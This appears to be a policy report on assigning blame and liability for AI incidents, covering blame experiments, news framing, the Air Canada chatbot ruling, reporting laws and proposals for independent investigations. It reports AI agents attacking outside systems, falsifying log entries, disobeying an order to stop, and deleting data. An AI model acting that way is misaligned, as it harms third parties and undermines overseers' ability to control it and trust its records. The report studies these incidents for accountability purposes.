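A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human in this way protects the technology.

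Elish's main examples are older than self-driving cars. One is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that would have cooled it. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had inferred it from a misleading instrument reading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

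Elish accepts that the operators' actions helped cause the accident. So a person can be partly at fault and still be in a moral crumple zone, if their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control. Vasquez fits this description in part. She could have stopped the car, but the safety board called her long distraction "a typical effect" of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly.

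An employee who approves an agent's tool calls is in a similar position. If the first 500 requests are harmless and the next one deletes a database, the log will record that a human approved the deletion. Amazon also attributed the Kiro outage to the people around the agent, calling it "user error."

The nearest human doesn't always take the blame, though. After the PocketOS deletion, most headlines named the AI, not Jer Crane or his company. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on operators, but they are a few famous accidents, and establishing how often this happens and why takes experiments.

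### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Awad and Levine (2020) led a set of experiments on cars in which a human and a machine share control. Participants read about an invented crash that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was steering, and the other was supposed to step in if something went wrong. Participants then rated each driver's blame and, in most of the studies, causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

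When only one driver made a mistake, participants gave that driver most of the blame, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control, compared with cars that had two human or two machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
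| Shared control, compared with cars that had one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Crashes presented as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The same articles, shown to a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap came mainly from lower ratings for the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car averaged 75.6 points and a machine driving under human supervision averaged 59.5, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. If people react to AI agents the same way, adding a human approver could make them blame the model less even if its behaviour stays the same. Awad and Levine expect similar patterns outside driving but didn't test any.

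They warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly when both the driver and the car have made mistakes. Their best sample, the representative survey, only weakly supports this warning. The human scored about 68.5 and the machine about 66, a gap unlikely to decide many verdicts. The same articles had produced a gap four times as large in the smaller group, so the choice of participants greatly affected the result.

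These experiments also can't show whether participants blamed the software or the company that made it. Awad and Levine asked about the car or the company and combined the answers as "industry". For an AI incident, that would combine the model with its developer, though people often dispute which of the two is to blame.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, found that how much participants blamed both automated cars and human drivers depended on how difficult the situation was. An incident report that explains why a task was hard might therefore change how much blame readers assign.

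But information doesn't always remove the imbalance. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports another experiment, in which participants held the driver primarily responsible even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Telling the public that supervising a machine is hard may not be enough to protect the supervisor from blame.

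### Calling an AI an agent or a tool

The driving experiments varied who made the mistake, but to test whether wording affects blame, researchers have to describe the same system in different ways.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) did this with a story based on *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's had promoted it as the creation of an algorithm, although a French art collective had selected, printed and sold it. The collective had apparently used code adapted from another artist's.

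Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, while others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. In each group, the story ended in either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI and of several people, and divided the money or the fine among the people. Judging from the statistics, the sample was about 320 people.

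Describing the AI as an agent led participants to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. The changes for the artist and the technologist were modest, each a little over a third of a standard deviation. The effects were larger when participants divided the money or the fine, at about half a standard deviation or slightly more.

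In the art experiment, treating AI as an actor mostly shifted blame from the person who used the system to the person who built it, so it may not always let companies escape blame, as some fear. If incident headlines have the same effect, "AI agent deletes database" would have shifted blame from PocketOS to Anthropic. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the operator and the developer, so the company might have gained nothing.

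The same paper shows that the total responsibility people assign can vary. In an earlier study, participants who saw the AI as more human-like gave it an average responsibility of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also gave more to the technologist and to the people whose work had trained the system, and no less to the artist. A reader can therefore blame the model more without blaming the company less, which reporters would miss if they asked only who was *most* to blame.

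The experiment's two descriptions differed both in how human the AI sounded and in how independently it behaved, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Participants may have responded to a different account of events, not just different wording. This weakness matters for incident reports because "the agent chose to delete the volume" and "an engineer used the agent to delete the volume" also describe different events.

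*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* only partly agrees with the art study. It found that describing the AI as having more agency didn't change participants' ratings of the developer. This also counts against the idea that such descriptions excuse developers, but it doesn't support the idea that they increase a developer's responsibility. The two studies used different stories and different descriptions of agency, so neither refutes the other.

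### Perceived risk

People can blame an AI more for one event without thinking that AI is more dangerous. Human-like features can even reassure them. Epstein and colleagues recount a driving-simulator experiment by the psychologist Adam Waytz and others in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. Calling an AI a "rogue agent" also makes it sound human, but the phrase suggests disobedience rather than competence and could plausibly make people trust it less. Critics therefore can't assume that anthropomorphic wording always makes people more afraid or always makes them less careful.

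People's fears may also depend on which stories they see. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find and classify the harms in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could report several kinds of harm.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
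|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

In all six countries, malicious use got more coverage than failures and limitations of the AI systems, which appeared in at most 21.4% of a country's articles. A story about malicious use has a human culprit, but in the incidents of summer 2026, the agents attacked strangers without any malicious person directing them. This difference may help explain why so many writers used the word "rogue", but no one has shown that it does.

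In the United States, coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. Malicious use was covered in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. For social, economic and environmental harm, the shares were 25.7% and 36.7%, respectively. The same risk category could also include very different concerns. Under malicious use, right-leaning outlets worried about governments making AI "woke", while left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading extremist content.

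When covering failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets concentrated on weak safeguards and right-leaning outlets on loss of control or human extinction. Readers of left-leaning outlets might therefore see an incident as evidence of a badly made product, while readers of right-leaning outlets might see the same incident as evidence of a threat to civilisation. Allaham and colleagues studied only articles, so they did not test whether readers respond this way. Their figures for right-leaning outlets come from only about 460 articles, and their sample left out most articles behind paywalls.

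*An Alien in the Newsroom* has the same limitation, since its "AI anxiety" index measures headlines rather than people's anxiety. Opinion polls can measure that anxiety, but a rise after July 2026 wouldn't show that the wording of the news caused it. People learned of the attacks at the same time as they heard the agents called "rogue", and the attacks were alarming however reporters described them.

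### Mistakes in both directions

Blaming the model too much exaggerates its independence. A reader who thinks OpenAI's agents rebelled may ask for better-behaved models without asking why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert. A company in PocketOS's position might replace Claude with another model but leave the powerful token in the same file, where the next agent or a faulty script could use it.

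Blaming users or settings too much can hide a fault that will recur elsewhere. Uber's other test cars of the same model ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg. If Uber had only replaced Vasquez, those cars would still have discarded the record of a pedestrian's earlier movements whenever they reclassified her. Uber changed the software to keep that record and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again and put a second person back in each car. A report that blamed only the driver would have given Uber no reason to make most of these changes.

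The danger is greater for AI models because thousands of unconnected organisations can use the same one. Suppose 1,000 firms use a model and each has a 2% chance of a destructive incident every year. After each incident, the firm blames its own settings and corrects them perfectly. There will be about 20 incidents in the first year and nearly 20 in the second, because about 980 firms have changed nothing. Retraining the model to cause half as many incidents would prevent about ten a year, including at firms that had never heard of the problem.

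Anthropic's July account of its own test incidents could have had this effect. A customer might have concluded from it that Mythos 5 was safe outside a badly configured hacking test, but Anthropic's later simulations of programming and data tasks showed that it was not.

### What the experiments leave untested

Anyone who claims that a misleading headline makes AI less safe has to show that the wording changes readers' beliefs and that those beliefs change what companies and governments do. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

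| Link | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists present AI as an actor | Counts of articles published up to 2024 | How they described the incidents of 2026 |
| Presenting AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible | Epstein and colleagues' experiment on art | Whether incident headlines have the same effect |
| People blame a machine less when a human shares control | Awad and Levine's five studies of cars | Whether this holds for software agents |
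| Descriptions change how dangerous AI seems | A simulator experiment on trust in a car | The effect of phrases such as "rogue" and "user error" |
| Misplaced blame changes verdicts, laws or repairs | Individual cases, such as Tempe | Whether the description made any difference beyond the facts |

Researchers could cheaply test whether headlines change whom readers blame. They could show each participant one of several accurate headlines about the PocketOS deletion, with the AI, Railway or PocketOS as the grammatical subject. Participants would then rate how much blame the model, Anthropic, Cursor's maker, PocketOS and Railway each deserve, and how risky they think AI agents are. They would answer again after reading a full account. If their answers still differed by headline, a careful article wouldn't be enough to undo a headline's effect. Otherwise, headlines would matter mainly for people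 who read nothing else.

Such a study would need enough readers to make a null result meaningful. With about 130 readers per headline, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two headlines as large as the one in the art experiment. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,600 readers per headline. With 100 per headline, the chance of detecting a difference that small would be about 11%, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

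## How laws and investigators assign responsibility

In law, the choice of cause can decide which company must report an incident, which one pays for the harm and which one has to fix the fault. These can be different companies, and a court can decide who pays without finding out what went wrong.

### The Air Canada chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada didn't refund the difference.

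Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this as "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

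Moffatt still had to prove negligence. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Rivers didn't need to decide why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that apparently nobody had offered evidence about who designed or programmed it. Even so, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, lists "hallucinated refund policies in 2022" as an early AI failure, apparently referring to this case. "Hallucinated" implies that a language model made up the rule, but Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI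 released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still gave scripted answers.

The right repair depends on which explanation is true.

| Possible cause | Remedy | Who would make the change |
|---|---|---|
| An employee wrote the wrong rule into a script | Correct the script and check the rest against the airline's policy | Air Canada |
| The chatbot used an outdated policy document | Replace the document and update it whenever the policy changes | Air Canada |
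| A language model invented the rule | Make the scaffold quote the policy word for word, or use a more reliable model | Whoever supplied the chatbot or the model |

Air Canada would probably have owed Moffatt the same money in all three cases. But if a language model had invented the rule and the airline had corrected only that one answer, the chatbot could have invented a different rule for the next customer.

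In the same ruling, Air Canada disputed Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare but offered no figure of its own, so Rivers assumed that the evidence Air Canada hadn't provided wouldn't have helped its case. If courts treated missing agent logs the same way, companies would have good reason to keep logs.

### Reporting laws

Incident reporting laws apply whether or not a victim sues, and some require the company to look for a cause. The table compares four sets of rules as of December 2026.

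| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Must the company explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | It must investigate after reporting |
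| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable models, if they have signed | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Yes, with a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, a short description is enough |
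| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | The same four kinds | 72 hours | No, a short description is enough |

The EU's definition is broad enough to include harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and few of the agents in the 2025 and 2026 incidents would have counted as high-risk. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems.

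Attribution affects when a provider must file an Article 73 report. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadline. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction would help an investigator who wanted to re-run the system.

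The general-purpose code matters more for models such as Claude and GPT. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and following the code is a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is the most demanding of the four rules about causes, but it starts from the model's output. In a case like PocketOS, a developer could thoroughly explain why the model wrote the delete command and still know very little about why the host erased the backups. Companies can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

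California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such deception.

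New York's legislature first passed a version with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's definition.

Under these definitions, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might not be reportable, although it was one of the most serious agent incidents of 2026. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below any catastrophic threshold, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents falsified some log entries, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but a lawyer could dispute whether the falsification showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

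The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have settled the matter more easily. Under that text, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. Trahan has since revised the text.

The July text also has an exception for harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. California has a similar exception in its definition of catastrophic risk. A scaffold is other software, so a developer that blames the scaffold might conclude that it has nothing to report. Anthropic first attributed its own test incidents to the harness and operations, then six weeks later called the models' conduct misaligned. If a reporting duty depends on the developer's first attribution, an incident can go unreported when that attribution is wrong.

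### Incidents that fall between companies

The American laws put the duty on the company that trained the model, which may know less about the incident than anyone else involved. Of the four companies in the PocketOS deletion, only Anthropic would count as a frontier developer, but the harm was too small to meet California's definition. It would probably still have been too small if the data had been lost for good and dozens of rental firms had closed.

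The EU's rules do more to connect the companies involved in an incident. A business that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the system's provider, and a company that builds such a system on someone else's model counts as the provider. But a hosting company in Railway's position has no such duty, and may see only a valid request from a customer's account.

Better monitoring by developers wouldn't close this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends combining mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and a channel for the public. A hosting company or a car-rental customer could then report an incident without first working out whose fault it was.

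*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) deals with national security. It would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and notify a government agency promptly when one occurs, following the example of aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Defining incidents in advance would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that an embarrassing event didn't qualify, provided that someone outside the company reviewed the definitions.

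### The draft SAFE AI Act

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law making AI developers liable for what their models do. On 19 November, three members of Congress released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, another sponsor, also cited recent incidents as a reason for urgency.

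A fuller discussion draft followed. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Such a rule would make some disputes over attribution less important. Under the draft, Anthropic would probably have been liable for any damage to the security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered, whether the harness or the model was at fault, because nobody had intended the attack and the firm had no part in the test.

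The rule would help less in the other cases. PocketOS was using the agent, so it probably wouldn't count as a third party, although the car-rental firms that relied on its software might. Amazon was both developer and user in the Kiro interruption, so it mostly harmed itself and its own customers.

Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". Suppose an operator tells an agent to free up storage "whatever it takes", and the agent deletes another company's files. The developer would argue that the operator had authorised the deletion, while the operator would reply that nobody could have meant that. They would then be arguing about what the operator had asked for rather than whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, and the best evidence would be the prompt and the record of permissions.

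### Other liability proposals

Other proposals differ in how much a victim would have to prove. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, so victims and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties. A victim would therefore still have to show what was wrong with the product.

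Under strict liability, victims have to prove less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wrote a model state bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The victim would still have to show that the AI model caused the harm.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developers as manufacturers unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It also authorises *joint and several liability*, which normally lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the cost afterwards. The customers of the invented bookkeeping firm could then recover their losses without knowing whether the model or the scaffold contributed more to them. But a rich company that was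 only slightly at fault may have to pay a bankrupt company's much larger share.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a business in PocketOS's position couldn't use it.

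Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act takes the opposite approach. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to give developers a conditional shield from liability in return for publishing information about their models. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for how they used AI in their work.

### Whether developers or operators should pay

The best argument for leaving responsibility with operators is that they control the agent's task and permissions. An operator knows whether its agent is sorting holiday photos or managing a live database, and can often limit the damage cheaply. If the developer paid for all the damage, a careless operator would have less reason to restrict its agent or back up its customers' data.

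The case for developer liability is that many operators have little control over the model. The Future of Life Institute argues that contracts push liability onto businesses with limited ability to test or safeguard the model. A developer can also fix a fault for every customer at once.

Both arguments depend on who can prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and each firm's agent does $10,000 of damage a year to that firm's customers. Each firm could narrow its agent's permissions for $1,000 a year. The developer could halve the damage at every firm by spending $1 million a year on training. The table shows the total annual cost, including the remaining damage, if each party spends only when that reduces its own bill.

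| Effect of narrower permissions | Operators pay for damage | Developer pays for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 90% of damage | $2 million | $6 million |
| Prevent 5% of damage | $10 million | $6 million |

Operator liability is cheaper when narrow permissions work well, because every firm then adopts them. If they barely help, firms don't bother, and only developer liability gives anyone a reason to act. Real companies could improve on these results by bargaining. A liable developer could require narrow permissions in its contracts, and liable operators could switch to a safer model if they could compare models. The law could also reduce a developer's share of the liability when an operator had been careless.

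The substitution test measures what this choice depends on, but the existing results are mixed. OpenAI's hundredfold result suggests that whoever controls the setup can make a large difference. But in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite a direct order not to, and few ordinary businesses could have discovered that before using the model.

The Institute for Law & AI also argues that strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not its safety plan was adequate, would lead developers to look for ways to make their systems safer. If they were liable only when a regulator could prove that the plan was inadequate, they would focus on meeting formal requirements. The institute considers the threat to innovation the strongest objection to strict liability, and replies that such liability only makes developers pay for harm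 they cause. But developers don't receive all the benefits their models bring to other people, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage some models that would do more good than harm.

Strict liability also does little if the developer can't pay. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. They want insurers to treat such linked losses separately. They also suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support for the largest catastrophes.

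### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A court can order a company to pay without establishing how to prevent similar incidents. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such cases.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what the agents did and why. They would establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of the model colluded and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the behaviour's origins in training and check whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

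The access METR asks for matches gaps in the evidence from earlier cases.

| Access | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | How often the behaviour recurs, and what stops it |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What each agent saw and did |
| Interviews with staff | Why people ignored a warning or released a model |
| Searching the training data with a classifier | How often similar behaviour occurred during training |
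| Retraining without parts of the data | Whether those parts caused the behaviour |

METR had much less access than this at OpenAI. Its later agreement with Anthropic is broader. Because a full investigation is slow, METR also suggests narrower early investigations so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

### The aviation model

For decades, air accident investigators have separated causes from blame. Under ICAO's rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability should be separate. The rules also restrict the use of sensitive records, such as cockpit recordings, for purposes other than investigation.

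The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to produce evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to its investigations, but can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. An engineer can therefore help to explain a faulty part without the board's conclusions being used as evidence against the engineer's company.

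Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and regulators often waive penalties for accidental violations. Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database for AI, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

AI investigations have few of these protections. A company decides whether to let METR investigate and negotiates the scope, and no special rule stops a claimant from using what METR publishes. The company therefore has good reason to keep the scope narrow. Strict liability might reduce that problem, because a company that has to pay anyway loses less by admitting that its training was at fault. It would still want to protect its reputation, though, and might face larger damages if the investigation showed recklessness.

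Researchers can re-run an AI model from any recorded point, if the company has kept the model and the records. This could give AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who can't re-fly a crashed aircraft from ten minutes before the accident. OpenAI stopped running the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack within two weeks of the break-in. That was sensible for safety, but investigators would need the company to preserve such a model after it stops using it.

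### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because model weights and training methods are valuable and a detailed account of an attack can help someone repeat it. Attackers also target outside investigators. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but the company then controls their time and equipment. Aviation investigators compromise by restricting access to the raw recordings and publishing their reasoning and conclusions. That works only if someone other than the company decides what is too sensitive to publish.

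Cost limits how many incidents anyone can investigate this way. Retraining a frontier model without part of its data could cost far more than the incident did, so researchers would usually have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but that money also has to fund its evaluations and other research. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would produce many more investigations, and insurers have an incentive to prevent further losses. But an insurer whose policy excludes failures by the model's supplier would save money if investigators blamed the model.

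Independence is the hardest problem to solve by agreement, because a company can decline to invite a critical investigator back. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. If the agency could demand records, it wouldn't need an invitation, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It would also have to be separate from the government bodies that test models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has more of the necessary expertise than most, but it was the operator in the July 2026 incident and would have been investigating its own decision to leave the internet connection open.
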